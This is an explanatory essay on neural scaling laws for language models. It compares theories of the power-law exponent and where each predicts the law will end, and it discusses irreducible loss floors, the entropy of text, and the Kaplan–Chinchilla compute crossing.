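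| Cutoff: a critical point in a finite sample | The correlation length reaches the size of the sample | A straight line rounds off into a plateau | Yes: smaller samples round off earlier |
| Disputed bend: turbulent convection | Possibly turbulence in the layers next to the plates | A slight steepening at the end of the range, or none | A theoretical prediction, with no agreed starting point |
| Omitted variable: the Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Wind forces that depend on the deck's motion | None, since this was a design rule and not a power law | Yes, but outside the rule: visible movement and earlier accidents |
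| Hard limit: Dennard scaling | Leakage stops the voltage from falling | Power per unit area, flat as transistors shrink, starts to rise | Little in clock speeds; a clear exception noted in the 1974 derivation |
| Hidden curvature: Kleiber's law | The relation was never an exact power law; the biological reason is unsettled | A gentle curve that looks straight over a short range | Yes: the fitted exponent depended on which animals were in the sample |

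## Why loss follows a power law, and where each explanation says it should stop

Stokes's law of drag and Dennard scaling both came with derivations, from which a careful reader could identify the conditions that later failed. But neural scaling laws began as fits to measurements. Theorists have since offered several explanations, which disagree about what determines the exponent and therefore about where the power law should end.

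Any explanation of the power law has to account for why it holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) redraws a sketch by Hestness and colleagues of error against training data. The error is flat while the model has so little data that it can only make a best guess, then falls as a power law with a single exponent, and flattens again at the irreducible floor. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the leading hypothesis is that the power law reflects statistical patterns in the data. Rival theories, most of them from 2026, attribute it to how networks learn.

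### The dimension of the data

In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan assume that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible data. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one face under a moving lamp differ in only a few ways, so they lie on a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold.

Let d be the dimension of that surface, and suppose that a network with N parameters divides it into about N pieces and fits a flat approximation to each. Halving the width of the pieces in every direction takes 2^d times as many of them, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). A flat approximation to a smooth curve misses by an amount proportional to the width squared, and the loss grows as the square of the miss. The loss above the floor therefore falls as the fourth power of the width:

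L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement in small networks that they trained to imitate other networks, where they could vary d. The theory is harder to check for language, where the 2020 exponent for parameters, 0.076, implies about 53 dimensions and the Chinchilla exponent, 0.34, implies about 12. These estimates differ partly because only the Chinchilla fit subtracts a floor, so a fair test needs both an accurate floor and an independent measurement of d. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) question whether the theory even applies to sequences of discrete tokens, which have no obvious manifold.

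If the data lie on a perfectly smooth surface, this power law continues indefinitely. But the dimension of real data may depend on how closely you look, just as a garden hose looks like a line from far away and a surface from up close. If finer resolution revealed extra dimensions, the exponent would shrink and the loss curve would bend towards a gentler slope.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2024) calls this regime resolution-limited and contrasts it with a variance-limited regime, in which a model of fixed size has far more data than it needs. The model's remaining avoidable error then comes from chance variation in the training sample. Regardless of the data's dimension, the gap between the model's loss and its own limit shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of training data.

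### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) replaces the smooth surface with a list of separate skills, or "quanta". Each skill, such as closing a quotation or continuing a numbered list, lowers the loss on the tokens that require it, and a network either has it or lacks it. The theory assumes that the k-th most common skill is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)), and that networks learn the common skills first. A network that has learned n skills still has extra loss on tokens that require the others, and for a long list the frequencies of those missing skills add up to about n^(−α)/α. If the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α).

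The theory also predicts the exponent for data. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from D tokens has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). The loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), always more slowly than it falls with parameters.

The evidence for this second prediction is mixed. The original Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.34, implies an exponent of 0.25 for data, close to the fitted 0.28. But when Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla measurements, they obtained 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, while the theory predicts 0.26 for data. Michaud and colleagues found more direct but tentative evidence when they used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills. The frequencies of those skills roughly followed a power law consistent with the theory.

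A list of skills can run out. The frequencies of the skills can also stop following a power law among the rare ones, which are the hardest to count. The loss curve would then bend as soon as training reached those rare skills.

### Summing the tail of a spectrum

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) works out what a finite list implies in a model simple enough to solve. Each item in a data set is a row of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and some combinations of those numbers vary much more than others. The model is based on the data set's spectrum, which lists the variances of these combinations from largest to smallest. In a standard set of small colour images and in text from Wikipedia, the spectrum followed a power law over a few factors of ten, with no gap separating signal from noise.

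Their artificial data have M underlying features, and the variance of the i-th is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). Suppose that a model has captured the first n of them. In simplified form, its loss is the total variance of the rest:

L(n) = Σ i^(−(1+α)), summed from i = n+1 to M, ≈ (n^(−α) − M^(−α))/α

When n is much smaller than M, the second term is negligible and the loss is a power law with exponent α. But n can't exceed the number of parameters, N, or the number of training examples, T. Take α = 1, a million underlying features and 1,000 examples. A model with 10 parameters has a loss of about 0.1, one with 100 parameters about 0.01 and one with 1,000 about 0.001. Larger models stay at 0.001, because a model can learn only a thousand features from a thousand examples. The remaining loss comes from the features it can't learn, and it falls again if the developer adds data. The formula that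 Maloney and colleagues matched to their simulations replaces n^(−α) with (1/N + 1/T)^α, which makes the loss level off gradually rather than abruptly at N = T.

Maloney and colleagues used "breakdown" only for what happens when the parameters and the examples both outnumber the M underlying features, though they noted that other writers also apply it to this plateau. In data without noise, the loss then drops to zero. If the training labels contain random noise, the loss falls as 1/T instead, whatever α was. Every published fit to ordinary text has an exponent below 1, so with such noise, passing M would make the loss fall faster. Maloney and colleagues doubted whether their kind of noise, independent from one example to the next, suits the prediction of text, and noted that no language-model experiment had yet shown the new regime.

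The same sum shows how little warning such an end might give. Real text has a floor, E, so the measured loss would be

L = (E − M^(−α)/α) + n^(−α)/α

This is a constant plus a power law, which is exactly the form that researchers fit. They would mistake the bracket for the floor and set it too low, and the fit would look excellent until n came close to M. The loss would then stop falling at E, above the fitted floor. Someone who already knew E could predict the end well before n reached M, because with α = 0.34 the missing term is already a fifth of the power-law term when n is a hundredth of M, but researchers usually estimate E by fitting the curve.

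Nobody knows the value of M for real text, or whether it is finite. The solvable model is a linear regression on random features. Those features are fixed, so the model leaves out feature learning, and it is trained to completion, so it gives no scaling law for compute.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

In these theories the exponent depends on a property of the data that is difficult to measure in text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tied the exponent to two properties that they could estimate. One is how fast the next token becomes easier to predict with more context. The uncertainty after n tokens of context, H_n, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). The other is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β).

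The derivation is short. Anyone who estimates the link between tokens from a sample of P tokens faces random error of about P^(−1/2). A link n tokens long is detectable only if n^(−β) exceeds that error, so the longest useful context, or horizon, grows as

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within the horizon, the remaining loss comes from the context beyond it, which is proportional to n* raised to the power −γ. The loss above its limit therefore falls as

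L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Data set | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They then trained small Transformers from scratch on samples of different sizes. The measured slopes agreed with the prediction, within 95 per cent confidence intervals, for fits that used up to 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and all 8 on WikiText. In a stricter test, they plotted the loss at each context length separately. The curves lay far apart on ordinary axes but fell onto a single curve when the team rescaled both axes with the measured γ and β, as susceptibility curves for magnets of different sizes do.

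This comes closer than any of the other theories to predicting an exponent in advance, but there are two reservations. The first is that γ was estimated from the losses of trained networks, because it isn't practical to count how often each token follows every possible long context. Several different architectures gave the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The second is that the analysis ignores the irreducible loss, as Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) point out in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Leaving it out makes a fitted exponent too small, by more than a factor of two in some of the cases that Barkeshli and colleagues examined. This could lower both the predicted and the measured exponent, so their agreement doesn't rule out the error.

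Cagnetta and colleagues expect their prediction to fail once the horizon reaches the longest context the model can take in, because more data can't extend it any further. In their experiments the horizon was a few tens of tokens. Leading models can take in more than 100,000 tokens, but with the β of TinyStories, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text.

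A bend could come much sooner. In WikiText, the correlation between tokens follows one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first power law because the horizon in their experiments stayed within 32 tokens. By their formula, a larger training set would push the horizon past that distance and change the exponent of the loss curve.

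### Power laws from data that have none

The loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers to predict the next point in random walks on a graph of 8,192 points and 53,292 randomly placed links. Each point had about 13 neighbours, the walk was equally likely to move to any of them, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially. Although nothing in the data followed a power law, the loss fell as one, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential fit had about 7 times the squared error of the power-law fit for parameters, and 24 times for data.

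Ordinary statistics explains part of this. A program that only counted how often the walker went from one point to another would have an excess loss that fell as 1/D, because the variance of an estimated frequency is inversely proportional to the sample size. The Transformers' excess loss fell more slowly than 1/D. The paper has no worked-out mechanism for their exponents, so it doesn't predict an end to the power law.

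The team also trained on four kinds of text, in order of increasing complexity: random text that matched real web pages only in how often one token follows another, text generated by a one-layer Transformer, text generated by a two-layer Transformer, and the web pages themselves. The exponent for parameters was 0.98, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50 respectively, while the exponent for data fell only from 0.55 to 0.41. So the data affect the exponents, even if loss can follow a power law when the data don't contain one.

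Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, proposed a mechanism that depends on the network's design. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the model must score it far above the others.

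Let b be the typical spread of the scores. For most inputs one candidate clearly leads, and a moderate b is enough. Some inputs are near-ties, and softmax can separate the candidates only if the relative gap between them is larger than about 1/b. If near-ties of every closeness occur, the share of inputs that remain unresolved is proportional to 1/b, and so is the loss. Training increases b at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/b². Writing τ for training time,

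db/dτ ∝ 1/b², so b³ ∝ τ and L ∝ 1/b ∝ τ^(−1/3)

As the scores spread out, the gradient that drives them apart gets weaker, and halving the remaining loss takes eight times as much training. Training is measured by τ, the running total of the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment at each step. In a single pass through the data, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) analyses the case of a single softmax. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore say that this analysis is more rigorous and includes the random noise in the gradients.

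The derivation holds only in an intermediate range, where b is large but still much smaller than its target, the spread that the data require. Once b approaches that target, the loss converges exponentially. This end to the power law would be welcome, because the loss curve would bend downwards, towards its floor.

For the final softmax of a language model, that range may be narrow. Liu and colleagues put the bottom of the range at a spread of about 4.55 and, using an idealised distribution of scores, estimated that text requires a spread of at least 6.87. If the target is close to that minimum, b has to grow by a factor of only 1.5, which takes 3.4 times as much training. Yet the loss of Pythia, a family of public models with up to 12 billion parameters, followed the one-third law for much longer than that. The spread of the final scores also stopped growing partway through training while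 the loss kept falling at the same rate, which the simple derivation doesn't explain.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore looked for the cause in the transformer's attention heads, which also use softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. In Pythia's largest model, the scores in some of these heads were still growing roughly as the cube root of training time. The team then trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's raw scores, which removed the final softmax from the training objective. The final scores settled, but some attention scores kept growing, and the last part of the loss curve still followed the one-third law. The final softmax therefore can't be the only cause, and attention is a plausible one.

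### Are the exponents universal?

In June 2026 Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed that today's language models all share the same exponents, and that changes to the data or the architecture alter only the coefficients. Their formula has a term for training time τ, one for the model's width m (the length of the vectors it computes with), and one for its depth ℓ (the number of layers):

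L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + E

The first term comes from softmax. The second arises because a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. This interference is inversely proportional to the model's width. The third term is based on evidence that successive layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out.

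A model with width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. In the best-shaped models, width and depth grow together, so the number of parameters N grows as m³ and the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). If compute C is split optimally between parameters and tokens, each grows as C^(1/2), so the loss due to limited size falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the compute would then remove 32 per cent of the reducible loss, compared with about 30 per cent under the fitted Chinchilla constants.

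The idea of a universality class comes from the physics of critical points. A fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable has the same exponents as certain magnets, although their critical temperatures are unrelated. Physicists put the two in one universality class. Near the critical point, the correlated regions are so large that atomic details average out, and the exponents depend only on the system's symmetry and number of dimensions. Physicists can therefore name the changes that would alter the exponents. For example, reducing an Ising magnet from three dimensions to two raises the exponent of its susceptibility from 1.24 to 1.75.

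In Liu and Gore's proposal, softmax and sharply peaked targets play the part of dimension and symmetry, but they say it is unknown where one class would give way to another. Cagnetta and colleagues use the same term for a nearly opposite idea, in which many architectures share an exponent that differs from one data set to the next. The measurements so far don't clearly favour either:

| Data and models | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
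|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis of Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Web text, two layers, standard set-up | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Web text, two layers, alternative set-up | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Random text with realistic token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| TinyStories, predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues | – | 0.19 |
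| WikiText, predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues | – | 0.14 |

The hypothesis does best on the Chinchilla data, which come from the largest models in the table. Liu and Gore also fitted their formula to Pythia and a third family, Farseer, with the exponents held at their theoretical values. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four of the Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. But a good fit with a fixed exponent doesn't rule out other exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. They warn that nearly all their fits depended on the range of points they included.

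The random walks may not be a fair test, because they lack the near-ties on which the softmax argument depends. The next point in a walk must be a neighbour, and all neighbours are equally likely. The low exponents for TinyStories and WikiText are a more serious challenge. Liu and Gore suggest that these exponents come from early training, when the model's predictions are still fairly flat and the data determine the exponent. This is plausible for small models and short texts, and researchers could test it by training one model on both collections for much longer and checking whether the two exponents converge on one third.

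Barkeshli and colleagues varied only the width of their two-layer models, so the prediction of one third, which requires depth to grow too, doesn't apply. If loss fell in proportion to 1/m, the exponent for parameters should lie between 0.5 and 1, depending on what share of the parameters encodes vocabulary. The alternative set-up, which adjusts initial values and learning rates as models widen, gave 0.50, at the edge of this range, and the standard one gave 0.35, below it. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and such small models may not have reached the regime that Liu and Gore describe. Even so, the comparison counts against the idea that choices of set-up change only the coefficients.

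### Where the predicted end points differ

| Explanation | What determines the exponent | What would end the power law | Effect on the loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | The dimension of the data | Finer resolution reveals more dimensions | A bend to a gentler slope |
| Skills in order of frequency | How quickly skills become rarer | The list of skills runs out | A stop above the fitted floor |
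| Power-law spectrum | How quickly the variances shrink | Parameters and examples both outnumber the underlying features | A stop above the fitted floor, or a steeper fall if the labels are noisy |
| Context horizon | Two measured statistics of text | The horizon reaches the model's context limit, or the links between tokens weaken at a new rate | A plateau, or a bend in either direction |
| Softmax | The dynamics of training | Scores become as sharp as the data require | A steeper fall towards the floor |

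Each explanation in the table depends on a quantity that nobody has measured for a frontier model, such as the number of underlying features in text or the sharpness that its attention heads are approaching. The largest models used in any of the tests have 12 to 16 billion parameters. From Stokes's derivation, engineers knew which number to watch and roughly when it would become too large. The theories in the table give different candidates for that number. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats the origin of the exponent as an open question.

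The explanations differ on what limits further progress and whether a new architecture could help. If the exponent comes from the data, a shortage of new text directly limits how far the loss can fall. Liu and Gore argue instead that the constraint is the number of training steps, so a developer with enough varied text could make further progress by reusing it. If softmax causes the slow decline, an architecture that doesn't have to concentrate its probabilities so sharply might have a larger exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues, however, suspect that the statistics of the text limit a broad class of deep networks.

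The link between distant tokens is the easiest of the unmeasured quantities to measure, because it requires only counting, not training. If the change of slope seen near 32 tokens in WikiText also appears in the much larger datasets developers use, the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues would predict the new exponent and roughly how much text it should take for the loss curve to bend.

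## Flattening that the law itself predicts

A loss curve can flatten without reaching any of those end points. When the exponent is small, each improvement requires a much larger increase in scale than the one before, and when the law includes a floor, the curve levels off as the loss nears it. Someone who sees only the plot could mistake either effect for a breakdown, although both follow from the fitted formula.

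### One curve on three kinds of axes

The 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, with its exponent of 0.050 and no floor, gives these losses:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | – |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 |

On linear axes, the loss drops to 1.88 within the first tenth of the plot and falls only to 1.68 over the rest, which a newspaper could report as AI hitting a wall. On a semi-log plot, where only the compute axis is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute takes up the same width and lowers the loss by a similar amount, so the newspaper could report steady progress. On log-log axes, the points lie on an exactly straight line, and a reader could conclude that nothing is slowing down. Sam Altman's logarithmic formula for intelligence, which the London Review of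 Books quotes as a sign of OpenAI's faith in scaling, fits the semi-log plot.

The steepness of a published line can also mislead. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that the axes of the 2020 graphs were cropped and stretched so that each line ran from corner to corner. The compute axis spans many orders of magnitude, while the loss axis spans only about half of one.

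### The argument from cost

Ord restates the 2020 exponents as resource requirements. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord said that the next halving of the loss would take a million times as much compute, and that the one after that would probably be "game over".

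In Ord's view, better algorithms speed up progress but don't change the exponent, because they reduce the compute needed at every level of loss by the same factor. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Together these give a twelvefold annual gain, which compounds to a millionfold in between five and six years. Progress can therefore look impressive from year to year even when it looks poor per dollar.

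Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare the same exponents with those of scientific computing. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, the error falls as the sample size to the power −1/2, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which scientists already consider a lot of computation. With an exponent of 0.1, a generous round figure for language models, the same cut takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science.

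Their "wall" refers to the resources needed for further improvement. They reserve the word's formal sense for an exponent that changes sign, so that adding resources makes the results worse. Their example is a computer that estimates the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together reduces the error until rounding errors take over, after which the error grows. They see no such reversal in language models and consider the debate about whether one is coming comparatively unimportant, because the exponents are already too small to sustain progress.

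They also admit that loss isn't an error in the usual sense, since zero loss is not obviously the best target. This weakens their comparison considerably. Cutting a total loss of 2 nats tenfold would bring it to 0.2, far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, which no predictor could do on the same text. Reducible loss is the fairer quantity to compare with a simulation's error.

In compute-optimal training under the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.15. In Zhao's derivation, the best split of compute between parameters and data keeps their two loss terms in a fixed ratio, so both terms share that exponent. A hundred times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss roughly in half. Cutting it tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than 10²⁰. Ord notes that the Chinchilla compute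 curve bends on log-log axes and calls this even worse scaling than a power law, but a floor of irreducible loss produces the same bend even when the reducible loss follows a perfect power law.

The usefulness of a fall in loss is a separate question. Because loss is a logarithm, halving it from 6 to 3 raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the correct token from 1 in 403 to 1 in 20. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* draws an analogy with chip-making, where a product passes through hundreds or thousands of steps and a small flaw rate at each one ruins much of the output. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake spoils it, raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the success rate for the whole task from 37 to 90 per cent. But this calculation doesn't show how much a given fall in loss raises the success rate per step.

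Forecasts of diminishing returns can also miss improvements from outside the training run. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of its computer programs that passed tests from about 65 to 75 per cent, and that even a trillion dollars would bring only 90 per cent. Records had already passed those figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models. Ord, too, allows that the value of AI systems may grow much faster than their accuracy, in which case the spending could still pay for itself. The cost argument is a reason to expect that reducing loss will become expensive, but it doesn't show whether the reductions are worth the money.

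### How a floor bends a straight line

Suppose a text reports a coin toss, and "heads" and "tails" are equally likely as the next token. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of one half and has an average loss of 0.693. A model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.714. Better training could lower that loss to 0.693, but no model could have a lower average loss.

The loss on any text splits the same way. It is the sum of the entropy, which is the average uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets the irreducible loss as the entropy and the reducible loss as the divergence. This assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would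 predict perfectly. If it would not, the fitted irreducible loss also includes the loss from whatever the architecture can never learn.

Let R be the reducible loss, with R = K·C^(−a), where K is a constant and a is the compute exponent. The total loss is L = E + R. Its slope on log-log axes is the percentage change in L for a small percentage change in C. A 1 per cent increase in compute lowers R by a per cent and leaves E alone, so the slope is

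d(log L)/d(log C) = −a·R/L

The apparent exponent is therefore the underlying one multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. When the floor makes up half the loss, the line is half as steep as the law. The Chinchilla constants, with compute split optimally, give these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Reducible share | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.85 | 3.54 | 52% | 0.080 |
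| 10²⁰ | 0.91 | 2.60 | 35% | 0.054 |
| 10²² | 0.45 | 2.14 | 21% | 0.032 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 | 12% | 0.018 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 | 6% | 0.009 |

The exponent of the reducible loss is 0.15 in every row, but the plotted line becomes almost nine times less steep. A straight line through the first two totals, extended to 10²⁴ operations, gives a loss of 1.41, while the law gives 1.91. A researcher might mistake this half-nat gap for a breakdown in scaling, but it arises only because the straight line omits the constant irreducible loss.

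Kaplan and colleagues suggested a thought experiment that shows why total loss can be a poor measure of progress. If someone added random tokens to every passage, every model's loss would rise by the same amount and the curves would flatten sooner, but the models would be no worse at predicting the real text. The distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and even a small decrease in that distance might bring a large improvement in quality.

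Image models have come close enough to a floor to test this form of law. Henighan and colleagues trained Transformers to predict web photographs, shrunk to a few pixels across, one colour value at a time. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, the fitted floor was 602 nats per image. Models approaching a billion parameters came within a few nats of it, and the reducible loss followed its power law nearly all the way down. According to the fitted curves, lowering the reducible loss to 1 nat per image would take 1,900 petaflop/s-days of compute at 8 by 8 pixels, 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at 16 by 16 and 2.7 × 10²⁶ at 32 by 32.

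The team also turned the 32-by-32 models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training them further on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Above about 10 million parameters, the models' loss on predicting pixels had nearly levelled off, but their classification error kept falling with size along a straight line on log-log axes. Henighan and colleagues inferred that much of the meaning in an image may lie in the "last few bits" above the floor. This is the best experimental support for the claim that small gains in loss can matter, though it comes from small pictures, not text. However, the last few bits take the most compute to learn.

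Leaving out the floor distorts the exponent as well as the forecast. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published compute exponents and finds that nearly all studies that fit a pure power law get about 0.05. For one set of measurements, adding a floor raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120 and the share of variation explained from 96 to 99.99 per cent. When Barkeshli and colleagues added a floor to a fit of six Pythia models, the squared error fell almost tenfold. They recommend fitting a curve to the total loss, because subtracting the floor, E, to get a straight line requires a very accurate value for it, especially at the largest scales, where little reducible loss is left.

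### The entropy of text

Loss on text has a floor because writers choose names, numbers and turns of phrase that the earlier text doesn't determine. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured this unpredictability with a guessing game. Volunteers saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right. From the number of guesses, Shannon calculated that English has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of entropy per letter (a bit is 0.69 nats) for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters. He inferred that the uncertainty levels off at about 100 letters of context.

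In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg, a German telecommunications engineer, reinterpreted the same data and argued that the uncertainty about the next letter falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of letters already seen, with no sign of a plateau. If this continued indefinitely, the entropy per letter would approach zero. A very long text would still contain new information, but later letters would add less and less of it on average.

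Language models can play Shannon's game with far longer passages. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, gave four models up to about 10,000 characters of context. On web pages, the loss per character was still falling slowly at the longest contexts, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. On poetry, the loss was higher and seemed to plateau. The web page results are consistent with Hilberg's idea of a vanishing floor, but the loss fell much more slowly than results at short contexts would suggest. Cagnetta and colleagues found exponents of about 0.3 for this decline and cite an earlier estimate of 0.23, based on compressing mostly news articles. Both are well below Hilberg's one half. None of these measurements can show what happens beyond the longest context tested, and a model's loss gives only an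 upper limit on the entropy.

The floor in a scaling law, then, depends on context length. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more context can remove and a part that cannot be removed, and shows that adding parameters and training text changes neither. So the loss of a model that reads longer passages could fall below a floor fitted to older models without the scaling law having broken down.

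The floor per token also depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer averages five characters per token and another averages four, the first has a floor per token that is a quarter higher on the same text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives 3 to 4 characters per token for English. At that rate, Chinchilla's 1.69 nats per token is between 0.6 and 0.8 bits per character, towards the lower end of Shannon's range.

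Even with the text and tokenizer fixed, the estimated floor depends on the assumed formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same experiments on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while one called Farseer gave a floor near zero. The paper defends a floor near zero by arguing that, in a finite data set, a long enough passage occurs only once, so what follows it is certain. That is true of text already in the data set, but held-out loss is measured on unseen text, which the argument doesn't show to be predictable. *Skaling* (2026) describes the sum of a parameter term and a data term as the field's default, and discusses a rival that raises the whole sum to a further power. Formulas that agree over the measured range can still level off at different losses.

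In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) avoided the tokenizer problem by measuring loss per byte, which for English is nearly the same as per character. They compared 77 versions of public models and 98 of their own small ones on web text from August 2026, most of it too recent for the public models to have seen. Their central estimate of the floor was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. This is below Shannon's lower limit, perhaps because the models use longer contexts and web pages are repetitive.

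A model with a loss of 0.45 nats per byte could still improve by 0.19 if the lowest floor in that range is right, and by 0.12 if the highest is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore lists the choice of floor among the main uncertainties in its extrapolations, ahead of the fitting procedure.

### The failure that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

The contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues found between their compute and data curves did not depend on the entropy of text. It came from how little extra text their advice called for. With compute C in petaflop/s-days, an efficient run would use about

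D = 2 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.27 tokens

Their data law set a limit on what any model, however large, could learn from that much text:

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

Putting the first formula into the second shows that the limit falls as C^(−0.026), about half as fast as the compute curve, which falls as C^(−0.050). Two straight lines with different slopes must meet:

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss from the compute curve | Lowest loss the text allows |
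|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The last row is impossible because the model would have to learn more from its training text than the text contains. Kaplan and colleagues reached the same contradiction by considering overfitting, which happens when a model learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text. To limit overfitting, the amount of training text would have to grow as C^0.54, twice the exponent they recommended. Efficient training would therefore apparently lead to overfitting eventually, even if no text were repeated.

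They also conjectured that the crossing might be where a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, about 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. At 4.3 characters per token in their data, this is 0.57 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower limit. The loss is also almost the same as the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, but the two teams used different text and tokenizers, so the match is probably a coincidence.

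Because the lines meet at a shallow angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way. If efficient runs used twice as much text as the formula gives, the crossing would move to more than ten times the compute. Henighan and colleagues found a similar contradiction in image models, and showed that changing the exponent for the best model size by only 5 per cent shifted the projection drastically. They also saw the learning curves of increasingly large models approach the data limit from above, as expected if the limit is real.

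Training runs long ago passed the predicted crossing at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Ord estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times as much.

Hoffmann and colleagues resolved the contradiction by finding that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. If the text grows as C^0.5, the limit in the 2020 data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute curve, so the two cross only at a compute budget far beyond any practical one. The Chinchilla formula removes the crossing altogether, because the compute curve and the data limit come from the same equation. The predicted loss is the data limit plus a positive term for the model's finite size, so it can never fall below that limit. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the 2020 advice largely to measuring small models and not counting all their parameters.

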